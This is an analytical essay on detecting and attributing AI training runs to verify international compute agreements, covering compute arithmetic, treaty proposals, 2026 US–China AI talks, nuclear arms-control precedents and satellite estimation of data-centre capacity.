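# Detecting and Attributing AI Training Runs for Verifiable International Compute Agreements

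## What an agreement on training compute has to establish

Under an international agreement on training compute, states would limit, pause or announce the largest computations that produce AI models. No such agreement exists yet. One between rivals would depend on verification, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, describes as one party's ability to attest to what another party has done. (The Board is a group of independent scientists and does not speak for the United Nations.) Here, a verifier would mostly have to attest to arithmetic done inside closed buildings.

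### Training runs and the chips behind them

A modern AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. In a training run, a program feeds the model one batch of examples after another, measures the error in its output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Training runs also include later rounds that improve an existing model, for instance by rewarding it for correct solutions to problems. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks. It doesn't change the weights, but it uses the same kind of hardware as training.

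The training compute of a run is the total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations, it uses. For frontier models, the most capable of their day, the Board estimates that this total has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. No single processor could finish such a run in a human lifetime, so developers split the work among thousands of AI chips, which are processors built for this kind of calculation, such as Nvidia's H100. The chips exchange intermediate results over fast links throughout the run.

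Model capability depends on algorithms, data and skilled engineers as well as chips, and states could in principle agree to restrain any of these. But anyone who holds an algorithm or a dataset can copy it and send it abroad, and engineers take their skills with them when they move. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects that draw power. The Board's case for compute rests on this difference, which allows outsiders to detect large installations, governments to withhold hardware, and verifiers to count it. The supply is also concentrated, since one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

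Counting chips does not show what a model can do, and the Board considers present techniques for understanding the inner workings of models inadequate for verification. An agreement therefore has to use compute as a proxy for capability. But Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out that the same amount of compute yields a more capable model as algorithms and data improve. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. The draft would ban all new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

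### The size of a run

Four factors multiply to give the size of a run:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

The third factor is there because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and so never sustain their peak speed. Take 10,000 H100s that run for 100 days, and assume a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each chip and a 40% share of that peak. Both are round assumptions. One hundred days are 8.64 million seconds, so the run comes to

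10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A single chip would need more than 2,700 years for the same work.

The formula can also give the number of chips needed to reach a total in a fixed time. Under the same assumptions, one H100 contributes about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days, so reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in that time takes about 290 chips, or some 36 servers at the usual eight chips each. The table shows how long chip stocks of different sizes need to reach three totals: the draft treaty's threshold for monitoring, its threshold for a ban, and the large run just worked out.

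| H100s | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 days | 289 days | 27 years |
| 290 | 1 day | 100 days | 9.4 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 2.7 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 2.9 days | 100 days |

The figure of 290 depends on the assumptions. Scher and colleagues assume 50% of peak performance when they estimate the cost of runs on a newer chip, and at that share about 230 H100s are enough. At the original 40%, a developer willing to wait a year needs only about 80. Faster chips lower the number in proportion to their speed, so analysts convert stocks of different chips into H100-equivalents before comparing them.

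Scher and colleagues argue that verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised and frontier development takes thousands of them. This argument fits a run at 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it fits their own limit of 10²⁴ FLOP much less well, since a state could exceed that limit with a few hundred chips given enough time. A verifier who can find every installation of 10,000 chips may be unable to locate 290. Under their draft, the parties would therefore locate existing AI chips, track new ones from production onwards and monitor their use. A low limit thus requires a nearly complete inventory of chips rather than a search for large runs.

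### Existence, size, purpose and responsibility

Detection means establishing that a training run or a data centre exists. If one state learns that another has a building with 10,000 H100s in it, it has detected the data centre but not a run. The number of chips limits how much the site could have computed since it opened. The size of any run remains unknown, because it depends on how much of the chips' peak performance the operators used and for how long.

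An agreement also has to establish what the computation was for. Ten thousand chips serving customers for 100 days perform an enormous number of operations without producing a new model. A state that treated exceeding the ceiling as evidence of training would accuse every large cloud provider. Training and inference overlap more than the definitions suggest, because some training methods have the model generate many attempts at a problem, which is inference, and then adjust the weights according to the results.

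An agreement also has to establish which developer and which state ordered, financed or controlled a run (attribution). The location of the chips may be a poor guide. Chinese companies have trained models on advanced US chips in rented Southeast Asian data centres, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, an Associated Press report of 1 December 2026. The chip designer, the building's owner and the developer can then come from three different countries, so an agreement has to specify which government is responsible for the run. The Board lists renting capacity in other jurisdictions as one way around verification that relies on the location of hardware.

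A verifier can raise a false alarm, finding a violation where there is none, or miss a violation that occurred. For a given body of evidence, reducing one kind of error generally increases the other, because an inspector who demands less proof will catch more violators but also accuse more innocent parties. Neither error rate means much unless the size of the violation is specified, since the same monitoring could catch almost every violation involving 10,000 chips and almost none involving 290.

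The response window is the time between noticing a violation and the point at which responding no longer helps. On the figures in the table, 10,000 chips pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three days, so an inspector who visits monthly would arrive well after that. With 290 chips the violator needs 100 days, which leaves far more time to react, but there is much less for the verifier to notice. If the aim is to prevent the model from existing, the window closes more or less when the run ends, because the finished weights are a file that can be copied. Late discovery still has some value for deterrence, because a state that expects exposure and sanctions next year may decide against the run this year.

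### What each kind of agreement requires

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and requires neither for smaller runs. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form the initial Executive Council that governs the agreement, and other powerful states could join later. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification. Inspectors at monitored sites would first determine whether the chips are training new models or running existing ones. Better algorithms could make a compute limit less effective, so the draft also restricts some research, relying on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance with those restrictions. Enforcement would range from export controls and sanctions to disrupting a forbidden project.

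Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low limit. They argue that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and that a limit set too high would do far more harm than one set too low. Their ban would therefore prohibit runs of a size that developers have already completed. They cite estimates of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. On the assumptions used above, the DeepSeek figure corresponds to roughly 1,160 H100s running for 100 days. People could keep using existing models, but a new run of that size would violate the ban.

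A cap between two countries also has to cover other countries, so the parties need evidence about third countries as well as about each other. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next developer would probably need a couple of years if both countries stopped but did not restrict the rest of the world. They concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, that verification could leak sensitive information and that technical progress could weaken the scheme.

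A pause stops the training of new frontier models for a time while existing ones stay in service. The purpose of a run matters more than its exact size, because the chips keep running and the parties must verify that they are doing inference. A pause still needs a minimum size below which training is allowed, or it would ban even a student's training exercise. It therefore has the same difficulty with small runs as a cap.

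A requirement to give advance notice is less demanding to verify than a ban. In the version that the Board describes, a developer would notify its own government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the computing provider would check for that notice before granting access. At first the requirement would cover only large runs. The parties have to verify that notices are accurate and that none is missing. The second task is harder because an unannounced run has to be detected by other means. Mistakes are less serious than under a ban, since a false alarm leads to an awkward question and a missed run leaves the other side less well informed than it thought. The Board judges such reporting technically feasible. It found much less agreement about verification mechanisms in the chips themselves, with expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of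 dollars to impossibility.

The last kind of arrangement may involve no signed text. States hold back because a rival has threatened to sabotage any project that goes too far, as in the proposed regime called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Such an arrangement depends on a red line, an act that a state has said or implied it will answer with force, sabotage or sanctions. There may be no declarations to compare with the evidence and no right to visit a site. A government would have to judge from its own intelligence whether a project exists, whether it is close to the line and whose it is, while there is still time to respond. A false alarm could lead to an attack on a data centre that was doing nothing forbidden.

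### US–China talks

Diplomats have not reached any of these arrangements. The current US–China talks date from President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, when he and President Xi agreed that their governments should discuss AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place in September within the two countries' trade negotiations, led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, the state broadcaster's account of a Commerce Ministry briefing.

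Xi's state visit to Washington followed. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported on 25 September that the summit had closed without a formal AI agreement. The next day both governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026), which also carried the judgement that the summit had brought no major breakthroughs. The White House also announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Its fact sheet did not define what would count as an incident, as *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) noted. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, added that dialogue must not drift towards global governance, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes for an international inspectorate.

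Before the two presidents met again, Bessent said the talks would cover a direct alert channel and the sharing of testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The September channel was still not working in mid-November, and VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the two sides were relying largely on direct contact between senior officials.

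Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump announced afterwards that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on their content, the timing of negotiations or how the two countries would apply them. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relayed Xinhua's account that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the military understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans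 in charge of military AI* observed that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding also concerns the use of AI rather than its training. None of the commitments announced between May and November limits training compute, obliges either country to announce a training run or provides a procedure for checking one.

Another round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese daily UDN, but it is unclear whether it took place. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the most practical places to start were incident notification, uncontrollable AI agents and misuse by non-state groups, and that competition over chips and computing power would make wider cooperation difficult. He added that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that China's rules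 give no independent evaluator a continuing place inside a laboratory during development. In the United States, such a role for evaluators is still only a proposal. A treaty inspector would be asking for access that neither country yet requires its developers to give outside evaluators.

The United States and China are also competing over the chips that a verifier would want to count. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and nine partners, not including China, signed a declaration on AI supply chains that includes cooperation against smuggling, VOA reported. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres. Beijing called the curbs on remote access "economic coercion", according to WPXI. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

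## What earlier arms control shows about detection and access

Inspectors' access to closed sites was already in dispute in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from a small earthquake, so settling a doubtful case required a visit to the site. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven, as Daley recounts in *Proving the Negative* (2026). The governments also disagreed over inspection procedures and treaty language. They never agreed on the full ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only category that required intrusive visits to verify.

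Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, points out that neither number came from seismology. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept. A hypothetical example shows why seismology could not supply a number. Suppose 50 tremors a year remain unexplained and inspectors choose at random which ones to visit. If one of the 50 is a secret test, three visits have a 6% chance of finding it and seven have a 14% chance. If ten are tests, the chance of finding at least one is about 50% with three visits and 81% with seven. Seismologists could estimate how many tremors would remain unexplained, but not whether the treaty had to catch a single test or only a long series, or what risk of exposure would deter Moscow from testing.

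Both sides of the test ban debate also used technical uncertainty to support their arguments. A state can muffle the seismic signal of a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. Opponents of a ban assumed geology and engineering that would make cheating easier, and treated any remaining possibility of evasion as disqualifying. Supporters stressed the difficulty of decoupling and the consequences of being caught. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley expects a similar dispute over how large an undeclared training run monitors must be able to detect, with what probability and how soon.

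Test monitoring has since improved a great deal. An international network of about 300 stations now detects the acoustic waves and airborne particles that nuclear explosions produce. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no clear violation of the test-ban treaties, although American officials argued for years over whether Soviet tests had exceeded a yield limit, and experts still disagree about a flash that a US satellite recorded in 1979. Much of the technical work came before the political agreement. The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body, spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later built into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Daley recommends similar joint testing for AI but doubts that there is time to spend twenty years on it.

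### How nuclear safeguards work

Nuclear safeguards are a closer precedent for an AI agreement than test monitoring is, because they cover a civilian industry that could supply a weapons programme. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The checks centre on uranium and plutonium. Baker explains that obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, and that the material is unusually easy to track because it is rare and emits radiation. AI chips are also scarce and hard to make, but they have no signature comparable to radiation.

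A state begins by declaring how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then visit the declared facilities, compare the operator's books with their own measurements, and check that each facility's layout matches its description. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. If the seals are intact and the recordings have no gaps, the inspectors don't need to remeasure the material.

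The accounts rest on a simple balance, which inspectors draw up for each part of a plant:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result would be zero if every measurement were perfect and nobody had removed anything. In a plant that handles liquids and powders, it is almost never zero, because instruments have errors and some material sticks to pipes and filters. It can also be negative. Inspectors therefore have to decide whether the result is larger than measurement error can explain.

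The IAEA sets goals for how large a loss of nuclear material it should detect and how quickly. The size goal is one "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. The time goal is based on how long the state would need to turn that material into bomb components.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | one month |
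| Highly enriched uranium, not yet used in a reactor | 25 kg of uranium-235 | one month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | one year |

In a large plant, accounting alone cannot meet these goals. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and draws up one balance a year, with a measurement error (one standard deviation) of 1%, or 80 kg. If inspectors accept a 5% false-alarm rate, they have a 90% chance of detecting a diversion only if it is at least about 2.9 standard deviations, which is about 234 kg, or 29 significant quantities. Inspectors make up for this with seals, cameras and more frequent balances.

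Compute accounting would run into the same difficulty. On the assumptions used earlier, a data centre with 10,000 H100s performs about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. An unexplained 1% of that is 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would allow for any new run. Nuclear inspectors also have some advantages. Missing plutonium still exists and someone may find it, whereas a finished computation leaves only records and a file of weights. They also have more time, since the shortest IAEA goal, one month, is about ten times as long as 10,000 H100s need to reach the draft's limit.

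### Sites that nobody declared

Material accounting does not help inspectors find a plant that a state has kept secret. The IAEA's original system concentrated on declared facilities, and Baker reports that it repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, which led policymakers to strengthen the system considerably. Under agreements called Additional Protocols, states also declare certain non-nuclear facilities, such as buildings next to a nuclear plant, and it is politically much easier for the agency to visit a suspect site. To find such sites, the agency depends heavily on tips volunteered by national intelligence agencies, which have spies and satellites.

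These reforms changed the inspectors' rights more than their instruments. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre on nuclear disarmament, includes such rights when it scores the strength of verification in 31 arms control agreements. The score covers the number of verification mechanisms, how deep the inspectors' access goes, how independent the inspectors are, and whether inspections happen automatically or only on request.

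Since then, according to Baker, the strongest widely used system in each of three fields (non-proliferation, US–Russian arms limits and test bans) has had no known major failure, and these systems detected the few known attempts at serious violations. But the sample is very small. If there were three attempts, a system that misses half of all violations would still have a one-in-eight chance of catching all three. The record also omits any undiscovered violations. Still, the weak point in the earlier failures may also be the weak point for AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that the search for hidden computing capacity will determine whether verification succeeds.

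### Why access is dangerous to grant

Non-proliferation inspectors enter civilian plants all over the world, but rivals have opened their military sites to each other much less often. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) trace this rarity mainly to the problem of monitoring. A state has to reveal enough to convince its rival that it is complying, but that access can also expose its weaknesses. If reassuring the rival takes more transparency than the inspected state can safely grant, no monitoring arrangement will satisfy both sides, and they will keep arming even though both would be better off if they stopped. Coe and Vaynman derive this from a formal model in which each side compares a deal with the outcome it expects without one. In an online appendix, they show that the main results still hold when both sides can arm, and they give further evidence from the superpowers'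 Cold War negotiations.

According to *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, the Belfer Center's notice for a seminar by Vaynman, monitoring data may reveal other military capabilities or targets. For example, a list of data-centre addresses would help an inspector plan visits, but it would also help a government plan the kind of sabotage on which MAIM relies.

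States have sometimes accepted such risks. Baker notes that the first US–Soviet missile treaties relied on satellites and presumably spies, but that under later ones each country reported the number, types and locations of its treaty-limited weapons and admitted the other's inspectors. The two governments first allowed inspections for intermediate-range missiles, then extended them to long-range ones, where more was at stake.

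The amount of access needed for reassurance also depends on the technology. Almost all military technology also has civilian uses, and Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that how this affects the chances of cooperation depends on two variables. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell permitted from forbidden uses. If the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to go inside facilities. The second is integration, or how deeply the technology is built into civilian industry and other military systems. The deeper the integration, the more inspectors will see that has nothing to do with the treaty.

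| Technology | Can outsiders tell permitted from forbidden use? | How deeply is it built into civilian life? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Largely, from satellite images | Hardly at all |
| Nuclear fuel and power plants | Partly; material has to be measured on site | A narrow, separate industry |
| Biotechnology | Seldom; one fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents | Deeply |
| AI data centres | The building often; the purpose of a computation hardly ever | Deeply |

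The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing verification system. Daley attributes this partly to the technology and partly to negotiators' disputes over commercial confidentiality, defence research and export controls. He places large AI clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. They are large physical installations, like silos, but one cluster can serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking a run there may also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

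Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where nobody can verify compliance without exposing economic or military secrets. They consider an "IAEA for AI" a fundamentally flawed way to control foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build many applications. They think states accepted nuclear inspections because a visit to a power plant revealed little about a country's conventional forces, whereas checking a foundation model would probably mean disclosing algorithms, training data and plans for its use. They instead propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that sets common standards for military AI, such as distinct hardware, so that outsiders can recognise it.

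This argument is strongest against an agreement that bans military AI and permits civilian AI. A cap on training compute applies to both, so a verifier would need to know only whether the chips were training and how much, not what the model would be used for. That distinguishability problem is still hard, but it is narrower than the one Vaynman and Volpe describe, and inspectors might solve it without reading the algorithms. The integration problem remains, because the data centre is full of other people's work under either kind of agreement.

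Their claim that the barriers stand regardless of political conditions is also open to doubt. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman argues in her later book that uncertainty after domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible.

### Baker's comparison with AI

Baker's 2023 report reaches a more hopeful conclusion about a narrower problem. It considers only rules on training with industrial quantities of specialised chips, with inspectors verifying compliance through mechanisms built into the hardware. For each obstacle to such a system, Baker looks for a nuclear verification system that overcame a similar or greater one.

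Secrecy is the first of these obstacles. States might have to disclose where their data centres are, but nearly all states already disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the superpowers even disclosed the locations of their weapon bases. Companies would worry about exposing their data and software, but Baker thinks researchers could largely solve this by developing secure inspection methods that protect privacy. Cost also looks manageable, since rough estimates put inspecting the chips in data centres at about the cost of nuclear safeguards inspections or less, provided that ordinary consumer chips don't create a loophole. Precedents and legal powers are lacking, but all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. Safeguards began with research reactors and later covered every nuclear facility in a state. Baker therefore advises governments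 to set up a limited system early, with powers that they can extend quickly when the political will arises.

One weakness of the comparison is that the precedents for overcoming different obstacles come from different nuclear systems, whereas an AI agreement would face all the obstacles at once. The superpowers disclosed their bases to each other under bilateral weapons treaties. The states that opened their energy industries to the IAEA had mostly given up nuclear weapons. No state has yet let a military rival's inspectors check an entire civilian industry on which its economy depends. The conclusion also depends on hardware methods that still needed research when Baker wrote. Baker expected states to accept a smaller burden of verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security ranked lower among their priorities.

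Other critics doubt that the comparison holds at all. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent method for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. This is a serious problem for one of Baker's examples, a rule that would stop a training run once the model reached a certain level of skill at cyberattacks, but less of a problem for a limit on FLOP, since chips and electricity are physical and measurable. An analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, argues that arms control counts and caps weapons, while AI is a general-purpose capability for which states compete through compute, chip factories, talent and energy. But a compute agreement would count only one of those inputs, so this objection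 is mainly about whether states would want such a limit.

War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classifies both the US–China incident channel announced in September and the planned dialogue as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and non-binding. The channel is not the kind of limited system that Baker recommends, because it would give inspectors no powers that governments could later extend.

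### A regime of advance declarations

Daley works through a reference case to show what verification would require in practice. In it, the United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of compute on covered chips. Runs above that threshold remain legal only if the developer declares them and accepts monitoring. National law requires laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. The two countries jointly govern a technical secretariat, which receives narrowly specified reports of chip use and compares them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence suggests a violation, the secretariat requests managed access to the site, meaning a visit under agreed restrictions. The two countries agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be.

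Such an agreement would give each side warning of the other's projects without holding either back, but both would have to want it. Daley assumes that neither country expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If the leader did expect that, it would have no reason to give warning, even if the instruments improved. The case also leaves out third countries, whose cooperation a real agreement would need.

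Even narrow reports can reveal more than intended. A series of declarations may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures may show how reliable a country's computing base is. Analysts can combine these records with satellite images, power consumption and job advertisements, and analyse them again years later with better AI. In Daley's view this produces a vicious circle. A state that fears such inferences restricts the data it provides, which increases its rival's doubts about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement point to those doubts and demand stricter proof, which requires more intrusive monitoring and revives the original fear. Better monitoring technology could therefore make agreement harder to reach.

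The circle is plausible, but Daley supports it with reasoning and historical parallels rather than a measured case. US–Soviet nuclear monitoring is a counterexample. It became far more intrusive over the decades, and in Baker's account the two countries accepted on-site inspections after years of relying on satellites. Whether the circle occurs in practice probably depends on how much information states must reveal to provide a given increase in assurance, which engineers can influence.

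### Limiting what inspectors learn

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make AI agreements credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. Experts from the United States, Russia and the IAEA pursued the same basic idea for nuclear weapons between 1996 and 2002, when they worked on instruments that would measure a sealed container of weapon material and show only a red or green light. No treaty has yet used these instruments.

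*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a design for AI data centres. Network taps record traffic between the servers and pass it to a closed auditing environment, where software checks it against the declared work. Only the resulting disclosure leaves that environment. The design uses subsystems that control the movement of information instead of a chip that both countries would have to trust. Its security relies on repeated recomputation, cross-checks and physical monitoring. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could replace the recomputation and cross-checks if they become practical.

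A yes-or-no output still leaks information if inspectors can keep changing the question. By raising and lowering the threshold, an inspector could use ten answers to place the size of a run in one of 1,024 ranges. The treaty would therefore have to fix the question in advance. Even then, daily answers would show when each large run began, which may be a commercial secret, so the parties might prefer monthly answers and accept later warnings.

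Daley says such a system needs "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can check for itself what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on a promise that they will ignore the rest. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but regards it as conjecture that a whole monitoring regime could achieve this against a hostile state. He wants technical bodies to test for leakage under repeated questions and in combination with other data before governments commit to a design. The restrictions would apply only to channels the two countries set up together, so each could still draw conclusions from its own satellites and intelligence.

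## What can be seen from outside a country

A state that has no right to inspect a rival's data centres can still watch them with its own satellites, analysts and spies. Arms control specialists call these sources national technical means, because a government can use them without the other side's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five that might reveal a forbidden data centre or training run: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. The list is based on a literature review and informal interviews with experts rather than on tests of the methods.

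Remote sensing has the best public record of the five. Companies now sell images sharp enough to show individual cooling fans, and the largest AI data centres cover more ground than most factories.

### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, explains in its *Methodology* guide how its analysts estimate the size of a data centre from above. They look for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory: rectangular cooling units with fans around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators beside it, and a substation connecting it to the grid. In China, a building often covers the substation, so only the cables are visible.

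The cooling equipment provides the power estimate. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the operator has to install enough equipment to remove it. The analysts compared the physical features of hundreds of cooling products with their rated capacity. They can therefore count the units in an image, measure the fans and estimate how much heat the site can shed. Two formulas lead from there to the chips:

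IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the servers and network

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment alone. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

The method works well for a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimates their combined capacity at 210.5 MW. The water flow stated in a permit document converts to almost exactly the same figure. The overhead should be between 1 and about 1.2 for a Google site, so the building's IT power is probably between 175 and 210 MW.

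Most estimates are less precise. Epoch AI expects its figures for IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which gives a range of 143 to 280 MW for a site estimated at 200 MW. Its analysts tuned the model on the same reference sites they used to measure its error, so it may do worse on unfamiliar designs. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The model also doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside.

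Estimating chips from power is even less reliable, because the roof hides the chips. The analysts usually infer the chip type from who owns the site and what the owner had recently bought. In November 2026 they cut their estimate for a Huawei data centre in Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, although the power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. If the new figure is right, the old one was 83% too high. The analysts had assumed that the site ran on about 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The new estimate replaces most of these with other models, including about 84,000 of Nvidia's much slower H20s.

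Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first on 6 November 2026. Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI, is second at about 946 MW. The table adds computing capacity from Epoch AI's site directory and a Chinese site from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* entry. The last column divides power by computing capacity.

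| Site | Owner | IT power | H100-equivalents | kW per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.27 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.10 |

The order at the top of the table means little, because the first two sites differ by 10%, well within the error, and an undated Epoch AI page names Colossus 2 as the largest. The last column matters more to a verifier. An analyst who knew that a site had 190 MW of IT power but knew nothing about its chips could estimate its capacity at anywhere between 90,000 and 235,000 H100-equivalents.

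### Construction and operation

Satellite images are most useful for tracking construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. The company reported on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows that workers had not yet laid all the foundations, and part of the foundation was still bare in late August.

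The same study describes a violation that aerial photographs exposed. xAI, as the company was then called, had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus data centre in Memphis, but photographs from the spring of 2025 showed 35. After public complaints it began to remove the extra ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12. A treaty verifier would do something similar, comparing a declared number with a visible one. However, the photographs came from an aeroplane that critics of the project could hire in their own country. The study argues that a satellite would also have worked.

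It is harder to tell whether a finished building is in use. At Horinger, Epoch AI judged the first building operational in June 2025 because coloured smears over some cooling towers indicated moving fans. Analysts later noted water vapour above some of the towers and cars in front of another building. Such signs show that equipment is running but not how hard, since an image doesn't give fan speed. The Horinger estimate also relies on public information that a secret site would lack. An official ceremony marked the start of land clearing, a local government announced that one building had passed its completion check, and the chip count uses a published rate of rack occupancy.

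### Sites that nobody announced

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The database focuses on large, recent sites, and most of its entries are in the United States, so the remaining capacity isn't necessarily hidden. The way analysts find new sites shows what a search for a covert site would involve. They start from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media. A newspaper report led them to Madison County, Mississippi, where they recognised Amazon's buildings by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana. They found other Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while studying a Meta data centre in Ohio.

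The Federation of American Scientists considers visible-light images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because even a very large one may look too much like other industrial buildings unless analysts already know its location. Wasil and colleagues are more hopeful, since image-classification software already helps nuclear analysts and might be able to search for data centres too. The Federation considers automatic detection mostly conceptual for now, because it would need many training images and a reliable way to tell data centres from other industrial sites.

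Governments can probably do better than a research group that buys commercial images, since they have their own satellites and enough analysts to search whole provinces. How much better is not public. The published data on China are certainly incomplete. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch's figures to compare countries, but it treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound and left out planned Chinese sites.

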